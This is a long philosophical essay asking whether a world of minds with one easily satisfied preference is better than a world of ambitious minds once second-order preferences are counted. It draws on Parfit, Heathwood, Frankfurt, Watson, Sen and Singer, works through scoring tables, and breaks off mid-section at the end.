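# Whether preferences about preferences make a world of satisfied simple minds worse

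## The two worlds and the terms of the dispute

According to preference-satisfaction theories in ethics, things go well to the extent that people, or other minds, get what they want. Part of the appeal of these theories is that each mind settles what matters in its own life. A problem arises when someone can choose which wants will exist. A mind that wants little is easy to satisfy, so these theories seem to imply that a future full of such minds is better than a future of minds that attempt a great deal and often fail. Many people think this ranking is wrong. One proposed correction appeals to preferences about preferences. People care about what sort of wants they have, and perhaps a theory that counted these preferences would reverse the ranking.

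The dispute concerns two worlds with equal populations. In the simple world, each mind has one preference, such as to be holding a smooth stone, which is easy to satisfy and always satisfied. It has no preference about whether to have this preference. In the ambitious world, each mind has ten preferences, such as to prove a theorem, to finish a novel and to be a good parent. In any year, six of these are satisfied and four are frustrated. Each ambitious mind also wants to have preferences of this kind.

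Comparing the worlds takes a rule for adding preferences up. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, set out the usual one, which he called summative. Each fulfilled desire gets a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, and stronger desires get larger numbers. The score for the life is the positives minus the negatives. The choice of unit makes no difference, but the rule does assume that the strengths of different desires are comparable. (Parfit himself rejected the rule in favour of one that counts only "global" preferences, meaning preferences about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole.) Applied to the two worlds, the summative rule gives these figures for each mind, each year:

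| | Simple mind | Ambitious mind |
|---|---|---|
| First-order preferences | 1, of strength 10 | 10, of strength 2 each |
| Satisfied | 1 (+10) | 6 (+12) |
| Frustrated | 0 | 4 (−8) |
| Sum | +10 | +4 |
| Second-order preference, not yet counted | none | 1, of strength 5, satisfied |

With a million minds in each world, the totals are 10 million and 4 million a year. Because the populations are equal, averaging ranks the worlds in the same order as adding, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether a larger population is better than a smaller one. The totals leave out, for now, the ambitious mind's wish to be a mind with such goals, because the dispute is about whether that wish should count, and for how much.

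Many people react against the arithmetic. The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading*, a wiki entry on a site for AI safety research, describes a civilization whose members do nothing but enjoy artificial bliss while robots feed them. It would be as happy as possible but have no art, love or scientific discovery. That example concerns happiness, whereas the two worlds concern preferences, but the same complaint applies to the stone-holders, who have no art or science either. Satisfying all their preferences does little to reassure people who object to that lack.

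Brian Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives a simple argument for adding up preferences. In a universe without life, nothing matters, because nobody is there to care. Once Chris exists, who cares only about building domino towers, building them becomes, in a sense, the right thing to do. If Dorothy also exists, and cares only about preventing domino towers, but twice as much as Chris cares about building them, Tomasik concludes that her preference deserves twice the consideration. Treating any number of minds this way gives a weighted sum of everybody's preferences. This is a decent argument for how to settle a conflict between Chris and Dorothy, who both exist and whose wants are fixed. It is much less clear that we can use it to decide whether to create a third mind whose only wish is for things to be as they already are.

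### Preferences, satisfaction and well-being

A preference, or desire, is an attitude of favouring some state of affairs. Tomasik's example is an animal in the rain that would rather be warm and dry. He also asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees has a preference, and is willing to give it an extremely small weight. The comparison of the two worlds assumes that the simple minds, unlike the thermostat, have preferences that matter as much as anybody else's of equal strength. Without that assumption, one could dismiss the puzzle by saying that the stone-holders are too simple to have real wants.

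A first-order preference is about something other than one's own preferences, such as a stone or a theorem. A second-order preference is about which preferences to have or act on. People appeal to second-order preferences most readily when a first-order preference looks suspect. Tomasik considers people who want a drug without liking it, and guesses that most of them would rather not want it. If such "meta-preferences" can override or at least compete with the cravings, a theory that gives weight to preferences need not imply that the cravings should be satisfied.

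A preference is satisfied when what the person prefers is the case. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, stresses that this requires no feeling of satisfaction. Likewise, a preference can be frustrated without the person feeling frustrated. Parfit imagines a parent who goes into exile and never hears of his children again. The education he gave one of them makes that child unemployable, and another becomes a petty thief. He wanted very much to be a successful parent, and he has failed, though he will never find out. On a theory that counts such desires, his life has gone worse.

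Some writers want to restrict which desires count. Parfit describes meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but the two never meet again and Parfit never learns of it. It seems odd to say that the recovery made Parfit's own life better, so he prefers a theory that counts only desires about one's own life. Heathwood doubts this restriction, since something good seems to happen to a fan when his team wins. This disagreement doesn't affect the comparison of the two worlds if every preference in them is about its holder's own life, such as a preference to hold the stone or to prove the theorem oneself.

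Well-being is how good a life is for the one who lives it. Heathwood separates it from how morally good the life is and from how meaningful it is. It also differs from how good the world containing the life is, so someone who ranks the ambitious world higher may be making either of two claims, which need different defences. They may think that ambitious lives are better for the minds who live them, in which case +4 is too low or +10 is too high. Or they may accept both figures as measures of well-being and think that a world can be better even though its inhabitants are worse off.

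The table also scores each mind by the preferences it has in its own world. An example from Parfit justifies this. He stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. To decide which evening was better, he compares the strength of the preferences he would have had in each case. If he would have been mildly glad of the party and very glad of the reading, then reading was better. Lack of regret is not enough to decide this, because if he would never have regretted the party either, each evening would be better than the other. By Parfit's reasoning, a simple life does not score badly just because an ambitious mind would hate to live it.

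### Wireheading

Wireheading means producing satisfaction or pleasure by altering a mind directly instead of changing the world the mind cares about. The word comes from science fiction about people who run a current into the brain's pleasure centre through an implanted wire, and Larry Niven usually gets the credit. His novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) opens with a man found dead in his armchair with a "droud", a current addict's transformer, attached to the top of his head. James Olds and Peter Milner had already found in the 1950s that electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain was rewarding to rats.

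The inhabitants of the simple world are not strictly wireheads, though critics sometimes call them that. Tomasik (2014) defines wireheading as the faking of reward signals, and the Alignment Forum entry uses the word more broadly, referring to "counterfeit utility". A mind that wants to hold a stone and is holding one has had nothing faked, because its preference is about the world and the world satisfies it. Rewiring an ambitious mind to want only a stone would be wireheading in the broad sense, though, because the rise in satisfaction would come from changing the mind.

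### Persons and wantons

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of second-order desires in 1971, when he asked what makes something a person. Many animals have desires and make choices, and some seem to deliberate, but he thought only humans can want to have different desires.

Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something or not to do it, and a second-order desire as a desire to have some first-order desire. A creature's will is whichever first-order desire actually moves it to act. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a philosophy department's summary of his argument, retells his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and might want to feel a craving for the drug so as to understand her patients better. She does not want the craving to move her to take the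 drug, so she has a second-order desire to crave it but no second-order volition.

Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions are essential to being a person. He calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton", and he counts all non-human animals, young children and perhaps some adults as wantons. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who may be equally torn between taking the drug and leaving it alone. The unwilling addict wants the desire to leave it alone to prevail, and when he gives in he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire prevails.

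The simple minds are extreme wantons, because each has only one desire and so has no conflict between desires to be indifferent about. (In a variant, the "approving simple world", they do prefer to have exactly the preference they have.) The ambitious minds want to have their goals and presumably want to act on them, which makes them persons in Frankfurt's sense.

The simple world has no persons in Frankfurt's sense, but that alone does not show that it is worse. Frankfurt thought freedom of the will desirable because it satisfies certain second-order desires. A simple mind has no such desires, so none go unsatisfied. The ambitious mind has a satisfied preference of strength 5 that the simple mind lacks, but a further argument is needed to show that lacking it is a loss.

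### Whose preferences, and what kind of change

At least three groups have preferences that could be cited against the simple world. The first is existing minds who do not want to be turned into simple ones, as someone proposes. The second is the inhabitants of the two worlds, where the ambitious minds prefer to be as they are and the simple ones have no opinion. The third is those now choosing between futures, who may live in neither world but care what kinds of mind come after them. By the definitions above, the choosers' wish is a first-order preference, since it concerns other minds' preferences and not their own, but it is easily confused with the other groups' preferences.

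Suppose a hundred people are choosing between the two worlds, and all of them find the simple world repellent. Their reaction may give them a reason to choose the ambitious world, but it is not evidence of how life goes for a stone-holder, whose score is +10 and would stay the same if all hundred changed their minds. The choosers' preferences therefore cannot show that simple lives are poor ones.

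Conversion, which turns existing minds into simple ones, differs in a similar way from creation, which brings new simple minds into existence. Parfit's best-known example is a case of conversion. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. If you accept, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. You would rather not be an addict, and you will always regret becoming one, but those preferences are weaker than the daily cravings. On the summative rule, the injection makes your life better. Parfit finds this implausible, and most readers probably agree.

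In Heathwood's example, a billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city that does not appeal to you, with friends you do not want and a career that bores you. You will also get a "complacency pill", which gradually makes you want all of these things and stop missing your old life. Turning an ambitious mind into a simple one is closer to this case than to Parfit's, because the resulting mind has no second-order preferences and so cannot regret the change. The only objection comes from the preferences the mind had before. Tomasik makes a related point that an agent able to rewrite its own goals will generally refuse if it judges the change by its current values, but can give itself a perfect score if it judges by the values it will have afterwards.

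Now suppose that the simple minds are created and nobody is converted. If you refused the injection because you did not want it, that reason no longer applies, since no stone-holder ever wanted to be anything else. Likewise, a defender of creating simple minds can point out that none of them gave up a novel or a theorem to become what it is, but this does not help someone who proposes to convert a novelist. The two worlds, as described, differ in which minds come to exist, so objections that depend on what happens to a convert do not apply to them without further argument.

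There are five positions on how to rank the two worlds. One is that the sum is right as it stands, and the simple world is better. Another is that second-order preferences deserve more weight than first-order ones of equal strength, perhaps enough to reverse the ranking. A third is that only preferences that already exist count, so creating new ones in order to satisfy them gains nothing. A fourth is that the wishes of people now alive about which minds should exist in future settle the question. The last is that some things are better to want than others, regardless of what anyone prefers to prefer.

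## The view that the satisfied world is better

The case for the simple world starts from a theory about single lives. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, defends the summative rule that Parfit rejected. He holds that one life is better for someone than another if and only if it contains "a greater balance of desire satisfaction over frustration". If only first-order preferences count, this rule gives the scores in the table, +10 for a stone-holder and +4 for an ambitious mind.

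Heathwood's rule counts every desire a person has for something for its own sake, so it should also count the ambitious mind's wish to be the kind of mind it is. Counting that wish at its strength of 5 raises the ambitious score to +9, still below 10. A defender of the simple world can therefore accept that preferences about preferences matter, as long as they matter no more than other preferences of the same strength.

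The simple world ranks higher because the ambitious minds fail at four things they care about, not because its own minds are simple. An ambitious mind that achieved eight of its ten goals would score +12 on those goals alone and would be better off than any stone-holder. This makes the view easier to accept than it first sounds, since its defender can agree that it is better to want a great deal and get it than to want a stone and get it. But the ranking depends on the figure of 10 for the stone-holder's desire, and it isn't obvious how anyone would compare the strength of that desire with that of a wish to prove a theorem.

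### The hedonist's shorter route

Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for anyone and only pain is bad. They can rank the simple world higher without a theory of preferences, as long as the stone-holders enjoy their stones and failure makes the ambitious minds unhappy.

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, argues that the best version of hedonism and the best version of the desire theory are the same view. On his account, being pleased that something is so means wanting it for its own sake and believing that it is so. A stone-holder that wants to hold a stone and knows that it is holding one must therefore be pleased. Heathwood values a life by adding up its pleasures, measured by intensity, and subtracting its pains, so the hedonist's figures are again 10 and 4 if the ambitious minds know how each of their goals turned out.

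If the ambitious minds don't know which of their goals failed, the hedonist and the preference theorist can score their world differently. Suppose each ambitious mind wrongly believes that two of its four failures were successes. It is pleased about eight goals and pained about two, which gives +12, so the hedonist ranks the ambitious world higher. The preference theorist, who counts whether preferences really are satisfied, still gives it +4. The scores can also differ over goals that succeed. Tomasik estimates that his own selfish preferences match what would make him happy about 90% of the time, and he mentions a monk who chooses to fast for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling as a case where the two diverge. An ambitious world may contain many people like the monk, who get what they want but are miserable in the process. The hedonist would then put the ambitious world further behind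 the satisfied one than the preference theorist does.

### Judging a life by the desires within it

A life spent holding a stone sounds dreadful to most readers. The defender of the simple world replies that they are judging it by the wrong desires. Someone comparing two lives she could live might judge both by her present desires, or judge each by the desires she would have while living it. Heathwood, following the philosopher Eden Lin, calls the first method Actual-World Subjectivism and the second Same-World Subjectivism.

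Parfit's choice between *King Lear* and the party showed that the Actual-World method can rank each of two evenings above the other. The method does the same with these two lives. A life of stone-holding fails all ten of an ambitious mind's present goals and scores −20 by them. A life of theorems and novels with no stone in it scores −10 by a stone-holder's present desire. Whichever life a mind already has ranks higher, so the method gives no answer when neither mind exists yet.

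In a more everyday example, Heathwood has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine and prefers his usual food, which barely excites him. If he tried the new food, he would love it and be very glad he had. Judged by his present desires, the usual meal is better for him, which is hard to believe. The example is persuasive, but some of its force may come from a desire he has all along, to enjoy his dinner. A stone-holder and a novelist need not share any such desire.

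Self-sacrifice gives another reason to judge a life by the desires satisfied within it. Heathwood discusses a case from the philosopher Mark Overvold, in which a father of modest means gives up his life so that the insurance money will send his four sons to college. He knows what he is doing and prefers this to living on. If the best life for a person were the one he prefers on reflection, the father would have sacrificed nothing. Heathwood thinks the father obviously sacrificed a great deal, because the longer life would have contained a better balance of satisfied desire. A life can therefore be better for someone who does not want it. The defender of the simple world needs this claim, since hardly any ambitious mind wants to be a stone-holder.

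### The Brand-New Life

Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that one can satisfy preferences by changing the facts to fit them or by changing the preferences to fit the facts. In Heathwood's case, a billionaire offers to change your preferences with a complacency pill. Heathwood designs the case to be hard to dismiss. Your old life is a fine one by any reasonable standard, with ups and downs and some unfulfilled desires. The pill works gradually, so that you survive the change even if staying the same person requires psychological continuity. The new life, which he calls the Brand-New Life, will satisfy far more of the desires you have while living it than your old life would have.

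Heathwood says he wouldn't contemplate accepting the new life. He nevertheless holds that it would be better for him, whichever life he chose, and says that refusing it does not seem irrational. These claims conflict only if it is always irrational to choose what is worse for oneself. Parfit included that principle in what he called the Self-Interest Theory, which holds that each person's one supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. He argued at length that the theory is false.

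Well-being is not the only thing at stake in some ordinary choices. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, describes Korva, a student who loves meat and comes to think that buying it from factory farms is wrong. If she gives it up, she enjoys her meals less, her health suffers, and her friends and family keep making fun of her. Heathwood stipulates that there really are strong moral reasons against buying the meat, so Korva would lead a morally better life if she gave it up, even though she would be worse off. He also thinks that a life can be good by being meaningful or by showing excellence at something worthwhile, and that mastering a difficult activity can lower a person's well-being. In his view, the fact that a life would benefit you is a reason to choose it, but not a decisive one.

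It is less clear that any of this explains refusing the pill. Suppose you would be just as good at your new career, it would be just as useful to others, and your old friends would soon get over your departure. Many people would probably still refuse, because they are attached to the family and work they already have. That seems a good enough reason, but it is awkward for a desire theorist.

Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, reports an argument for desire theories that has two premises. People have reason to do only what will satisfy their desires, and they always have some reason to do what is good for them. The argument concludes that what is good for them must be the satisfaction of their desires. In the case of the pill, you have no present desire for the new city, the new friends or the new career. If only your present desires give you reasons, then unless you want satisfaction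 as such, you have no reason to accept the new life, and it is false that people always have some reason to do what is good for them. If the desires you would acquire also give you reasons, you have a strong reason to accept, and refusing is rational only if your attachments outweigh it. Heathwood leaves the question of what makes refusal rational for another time.

So his two claims are consistent, but a desire theorist who holds both must either give up one argument for the theory or explain why attachments weigh so much. Separating well-being from rational choice also limits what we can conclude from the scores of 10 and 4. If you can reasonably turn down the life that is better for you, then perhaps someone choosing between the two worlds can reasonably turn down the one whose inhabitants are better off. To rule this out, a defender of the simple world must add the premise that the world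 with more well-being is better. Utilitarians accept that premise, but it is not part of Heathwood's theory of well-being.

The defender can still reply that such attachments are a reason against converting existing minds, not against creating simple ones.

### Creating a preference in order to fulfil it

Many people would object before anything is added up. They think that helping people means giving them what they already want, and that creating new wants to satisfy helps nobody. The following argument is meant to show that they are wrong.

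Ann creates a mind that wants to hold a smooth stone. Ben finds it and gives it one. Ben has surely done some good. It can't matter that Ann caused the desire, because every desire has a cause, and if that disqualified a desire, nobody could ever help anybody. If Ann's act was neutral, then the two acts together did some good. It is hard to see why this should depend on there being two people, so Carol, who creates such a mind and gives it the stone herself, does good too. If she does this a million times, she has produced the simple world.

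An opponent could say that Ann's act was bad enough to cancel the good that Ben did, because creating a desire is as bad as satisfying it is good. Parents create many desires by having a child, so on this view having a child who gets everything she wants is neutral, and having one who misses out on anything is bad. Most people will find that harder to believe than the claim that Carol did some good.

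The argument has a gap, however. Ben does good by handing over the stone because the mind would otherwise have gone on wanting a stone it didn't have, so he moves its score from −10 to +10. Showing that Carol did good requires a different premise, that a satisfied desire (+10) is better than no desire (0). An opponent can deny this and still fully approve of what Ben did. Similarly, keeping a promise is better than breaking it, but a man who promises people that he will touch his nose, and then touches it, hasn't done anyone any good.

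Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter of his *Practical Ethics*, denies the premise. He holds that creating a preference and then satisfying it is in itself neither good nor bad. He compares an unsatisfied preference to a debit in a ledger, which satisfaction merely cancels. People who know they will eat well in the evening may take a walk to work up an appetite, but nobody makes himself thirsty just because there will be plenty of water. Singer explains that the walkers want the pleasure of the meal anyway, and the appetite is a means to it.

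The example of thirst is weaker than it looks, because thirst is unpleasant until one drinks. A stone-holder has its stone from the start, so it never wants a stone it lacks. Singer also admits that the ledger implies it would have been better if none of us had been born, since nobody satisfies every desire and even the best life anyone can realistically hope for leaves a small debit. To avoid this conclusion, he suggests that some kinds of life may have a value that doesn't depend on preferences.

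Without that addition, the simple world is still ahead on the ledger, and by more than before. The stone-holder's score falls from +10 to 0, but the ambitious mind's successes also count for nothing, and its four failures leave it at −8. An opponent who denies the premise in Singer's way can say that there is no point in creating stone-holders, but not that it would be better to create ambitious minds instead.

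### Replaceability

Anyone who accepts that satisfied desires are worth creating has to consider whether they are worth creating at the expense of existing minds. Singer approaches this question through a claim by the essayist Leslie Stephen, who wrote in 1896 that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer calls the reasoning behind this claim the replaceability argument. According to this argument, if we kill one animal and replace it with another that will have as pleasant a life as the first would have had, the benefit to the second makes up for the loss to the first.

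Whether a utilitarian should accept this depends on whose good counts. On what Singer calls the total view, we should maximize total well-being, even if the best way to do that is to create new beings. On the prior-existence view, we should count only those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. On the total view, minds are rather like receptacles for something valuable, and breaking one doesn't matter if another can take its contents. Singer warns against taking the metaphor too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from a mind.

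The total view does not require the replacement to be the same kind of creature. Singer observes that if it is good to create happy life, then presumably the planet should hold as many happy beings as it can. On that reasoning, unless there is some reason to prefer people, we ought to eliminate almost all of them to make way for much larger numbers of small, happy animals. Giving the two worlds equal populations hides this consequence. If a stone-holder needed a tenth of the food and space an ambitious mind needs, a planet that supports a million ambitious minds could support ten million stone-holders, for a total of 100 million a year against 4 million.

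Two cases from Parfit make it hard to avoid this conclusion by adopting the prior-existence view. A woman who is three months pregnant can take a harmless pill that will prevent her child from having a serious defect. A second woman, who is not yet pregnant, can avoid the same defect only by waiting three months to conceive, in which case she will have a different child. If neither woman prevents the defect, they seem to have done equally wrong. Yet the second woman's child can't complain, because its life is worth living and it would not have existed if she had waited. Anyone who blames its mother is giving weight to the better life of a child who was never conceived. Singer regards this as a step towards accepting replaceability.

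He tries to avoid the last step by exempting self-aware beings that have desires about their own future. Killing such a being frustrates those desires, whereas a merely conscious animal has no such desires. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this doesn't make self-aware beings irreplaceable. If other people's preferences can outweigh even a desire to live, he asked, why can't newly created preferences outweigh it? In the running example, suppose that killing an ambitious mind, with all its plans, counts as −60. The stone-holder that replaces it scores 6 more each year, so it makes up the loss in ten years. If the ambitious mind's satisfied wish to be ambitious also counts, the stone-holder scores only 1 more each year and takes sixty years to make up the loss.

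Singer answers Hart with the ledger. Satisfying a newly created preference only cancels the debit from creating it, so it can't make up for another desire that has been thwarted. A defender of the simple world who counts +10 as better than nothing can't give this answer. He has to accept that painlessly replacing ambitious minds with stone-holders would in principle be an improvement, or else add a prohibition on killing that doesn't come from the sum. This is probably the most serious problem for the view. It doesn't show that the ranking is wrong when nobody has to die, but the rule that produces the ranking also favors the replacement.

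### What the contrary intuition may rest on

Many people will still feel that the simple world is worse. The defender's main reply is that they have not managed to imagine it. Someone who tries to picture holding a stone all day will probably picture being bored. But Heathwood argues that anyone who is bored necessarily wants to be doing something else. A bored stone-holder would therefore have a second, frustrated preference, and would not be the mind in the example.

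Heathwood finds a similar slip in one of Parfit's thought experiments. Parfit compares fifty years of extremely high quality, full of love and achievement, with an indefinitely long life that contains a few small pleasures each day. He thinks the short life is better, although the summative rule seems to favour the long one. Parfit then remarks that he would probably prefer the short life even while living the long one. Heathwood points out that this preference changes the sum, because its constant frustration may well outweigh the small pleasures. To test the rule fairly, one has to imagine a Parfit who lives the long life without ever thinking about the short one.

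Heathwood also quotes the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who discussed a similar case in 1927 and blamed the contrary intuition on people's difficulty in imagining enormous lengths of time. That explanation doesn't apply here, since the stone-holders and the ambitious minds live equally long. But the point about the hidden wish is still relevant, because a person picturing the simple world may well imagine the stone-holders having a faint wish for something more.

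He may also suppose that they have settled for little because they could not get more. Heathwood grants that it seems unfortunate when someone who can't get what he really wants adapts his preferences to his situation, and that desire theories may be unable to explain why. But the stone-holders have not adapted to anything, and they would not benefit from being given the things an ambitious mind would miss in their place. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that one can benefit someone by giving her things she will never take any interest in.

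These replies probably explain some of the intuition. If they explained all of it, the intuition should disappear when people think about simple minds they can easily picture as content. Singer describes a Happy Sheep Universe, in which the only sentient beings are sheep that have plenty of grass and die quickly and without suffering once their offspring are mature. He finds it obvious that this is better than a universe with no sentient life, and it is easy to believe that the sheep are doing well. But few people would want sheep to replace everyone on Earth, even if nobody were killed and the sheep had the higher score.

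Heathwood explains the part that remains by saying that people judge a life of only base pleasures unfavourably because it ranks low in dignity, virtue or achievement, even though it ranks high in well-being. The same may be true of their reaction to the stone-holders. But anyone who gives this explanation grants that a stone-holder's life lacks something of value, and a critic may rank the ambitious world higher for that reason.

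## The view that second-order preferences carry more weight

Unlike a stone-holder, an ambitious mind has a satisfied wish about what sort of mind to be. Someone who thinks the simple world is worse may hope that this wish makes up the difference. But if the wish counts at its ordinary strength of 5, the ambitious mind is still one point behind.

The critic can reply that preferences about preferences deserve more weight than others. Suppose each one counts for *w* times its strength. The ambitious mind then scores 4 + 5*w*, which is more than 10 only if *w* is more than 1.2. The extra weight needed is small, but the critic has to justify it with a reason that would persuade people who don't already prefer the ambitious world.

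The threshold depends on how strong the wish is. At strength 7, the wish would put the ambitious mind ahead by 11 to 10 without any extra weight. At strength 2, the same as each of the mind's goals, it would have to count for more than three times its strength to put that mind ahead.

Giving second-order preferences a large weight has a drawback. The preference is only to have goals of a certain kind, so it is satisfied even if the mind fails to achieve any of them.

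| Weight *w* | Simple mind | Ambitious mind, six goals met | Ambitious mind, no goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +4 | −20 |
| 1 | +10 | +9 | −15 |
| 1.2 | +10 | +10 | −14 |
| 2 | +10 | +14 | −10 |
| 6 | +10 | +34 | +10 |

At a weight of 6, a mind that has failed at everything it tried is as well off as a stone-holder. Most people who prefer the ambitious world would not want to say that, so they need a reason to give second-order preferences extra weight, but not as much as 6.

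### Making a desire one's own

An unwilling addict wants to take a drug and also wants to leave it alone, and both desires are literally his. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) holds that by wanting the second desire to prevail, the addict identifies himself with it, makes it "more truly his own", and withdraws himself from the craving.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his idea also suggests an argument about well-being. If getting what you want is good for you because you want it, then perhaps it is better for you the more fully the want is yours. A craving that someone has fought for years is his mainly in the sense that he experiences it, like a toothache, so satisfying it may well do him less good.

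This argument gives the extra weight to the desires that a person endorses, not to the endorsement. Suppose that each of the ambitious mind's ten goals counts for *m* times its strength because the mind identifies with it. The goals then contribute 12*m* − 8*m*, or 4*m*, and adding the wish itself at its ordinary 5 gives 4*m* + 5, which is more than 10 when *m* is more than 1.25. The premium is about the same size as before, but it now applies to failures too. A mind that met only four of its ten goals would score −4*m* on them, so a larger *m* would lower its score. That seems right, since it is worse to fail at something you care about wholeheartedly. Identification therefore helps the ambitious world only because its inhabitants succeed more often than they fail.

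Frankfurt claims less for second-order volitions than the argument needs. He says that a person may form them capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake, and that they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. Someone might want to be ambitious because a cousin he envies is ambitious. It is hard to see why a wish formed this way should count for more than his wish to finish a novel.

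### Sen's rankings of preference rankings

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) came to higher-order preferences through a criticism of economics. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he objects that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to show what is in his interests, how well off he is, what he thinks ought to happen and what he will choose. Sen says that a person who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

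John Harsanyi had already given each person two preference orderings, one ethical and one subjective. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a summary of the article, Sen thought this an advance but pointed out that it leaves a person with no basis for choosing when the two conflict. He proposes ranking the orderings themselves: "We need to consider rankings of preference rankings to express our moral judgments."

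Suppose a man always prefers to have the larger slice of cake himself, but thinks it would be best to prefer that his sister have it, and second best not to care. He has ranked three possible orderings, and the one he has comes last. No single ordering of slices could express this, because he sincerely prefers to have the larger slice.

Sen's proposal shows that a preference about preferences can do something that ordinary preferences can't. But a ranking only puts sets of preferences in order, without measuring how much better one is than another, so we can't use it to decide whether *w* is 1.1 or 3. Sen also meant the ranking to express moral judgments. The man with the cake may well think that caring about his sister's slice would make him a better person without making him better off. Likewise, an ambitious mind that ranks its own preferences above a stone-holder's may mean only that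 its own are more admirable.

### Watson's reply

In *Free Agency*, the philosopher Gary Watson (1975) doubts that second-order desires have any special authority. He argues that they are simply desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. A person could also be a wanton about his second-order desires, in the sense that he does not care which of them wins.

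Going up another level doesn't settle the matter, because the same question arises there. If preferences gained authority by being higher-order, third-order preferences should count for even more than second-order ones. Suppose an ambitious mind wishes it didn't care so much about being ambitious, and this third-order wish, of strength 5, is frustrated. If each level multiplies the weight by *w*, the mind scores 4 + 5*w* − 5*w*². The score is 2.8 when *w* is 1.2, and it falls further as *w* rises.

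Frankfurt wrote that nothing except common sense and "a saving fatigue" prevents someone from forming desires of ever higher orders. His answer was that a person can identify with a desire decisively, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question. Watson finds this arbitrary, since it amounts to forbidding further levels. That is a little harsh, because someone who has really made up his mind has no third-order doubts, so nobody needs to forbid him anything. But an absence of doubts doesn't give a desire authority, since a stone-holder has no doubts about its stone either.

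Watson thinks the authority comes from a person's values, the principles and ends that he would say, when calm and not deceiving himself, define a good and defensible life. A value differs from a mere desire in its source. Watson describes someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong, who still shrinks from it although he no longer sees any reason to stay married. His aversion comes only from his upbringing, so it has no more authority over him than hunger does, even though it may look like a moral judgment.

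On Watson's account, people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to be moved by. Someone who judges that a theorem is worth proving naturally wants her desire to prove it to prevail over her desire to go to bed. This second-order desire comes from her judgment, and so does whatever authority it has.

This is a problem for anyone defending the ambitious world. If the ambitious minds want to be ambitious only because their schools praised ambition, the wish is like the aversion to divorce and deserves no extra weight. If they want it because they have judged that theorems and novels are worth the trouble, the extra weight belongs to the goals they judged worthwhile, four of which fail. The wish to have those goals then seems to follow from that judgment rather than add value of its own. If we stop counting the wish separately,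 the score is 4*m*, and the ambitious mind outscores the stone-holder only if its goals count for more than two and a half times their strength.

Watson thinks that having a desire can itself be valuable. He imagines a world in which people never feel hungry and get their nourishment from tasteless capsules. Many of us would feel uneasy about this world, because we think an appetite is worth having as well as satisfying. An ambitious mind may feel the same about its ambitions. But hunger is worth having largely because it makes eating a pleasure, and it is less obvious that an ambition that fails is worth having for a similar reason.

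### A more modest role

A more modest view of second-order preferences survives Watson's objection. On this view, they are preferences about one's own preferences, and they belong in the same ordering as preferences about food, work and friends. They give people reasons to change or preserve their other preferences but have no further authority.

Suppose Maya prefers staying in to going out, but wishes she preferred going out. Her wish gives her a reason to join a choir, if that might make her more sociable over time, but not to go to a party tonight and be miserable, unless going would also help to change her. She might also conclude that she should get rid of the wish instead, because it spoils her evenings at home.

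The modest view seems right about Maya, and it sets *w* at 1. The ambitious mind's wish gives it a reason to refuse a pill that would turn it into a stone-holder. But the wish adds only its ordinary 5 to the score, so the simple world still scores higher.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues take a similar view in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which calls for research on how AI systems alter what people want. They think any ethics of preference change needs "meta-preferences", and they mention people who have racist or sexist instincts but wish they did not. However, they add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference.

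They also point out that we may have to consult a person's meta-preferences before we know which of her other preferences to count. The modest view leaves this out. Many theories count only idealized preferences, meaning the ones a person would have with full information and plenty of time to reflect. But choosing calm reflection as the standard is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel that their true preferences come out at more emotional moments. This is a good reason to use meta-preferences to select which preferences count, but not to give them more weight. Selecting preferences this way doesn't change either score in the example, because the ambitious mind endorses all ten of its goals and the stone-holder has no meta-preferences to consult.

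In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) asks what should count as value once AI can do most cognitive work. An online platform might become very good at satisfying wants that it helped create. Ruan argues that satisfying such wants is not equivalent to the flourishing that comes with a commitment that is informed, reflectively endorsed and open to revision.

Whoever made the stone-holders chose their one want for them, and they cannot revise it, so by Ruan's standard they are not flourishing. If the maker of the ambitious minds also chose their goals, the difference is that these minds can think about their goals and change them. The standard explains why someone might rate the stone-holders low. But it belongs to a theory in which the capability to flourish replaces preference satisfaction as the ultimate measure of value, and in which the different parts of flourishing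 are preferably kept separate. It therefore doesn't give a preference theorist a value for *w*.

### Unwanted desires and the problem of pain

The best intuitive support for this view comes from Parfit's case of the addictive drug, in which you regret having a craving that you can always satisfy at once. Parfit deliberately makes the regret weak. The craving becomes painful only if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour, and you never have to. You dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and carrying supplies around is a minor nuisance.

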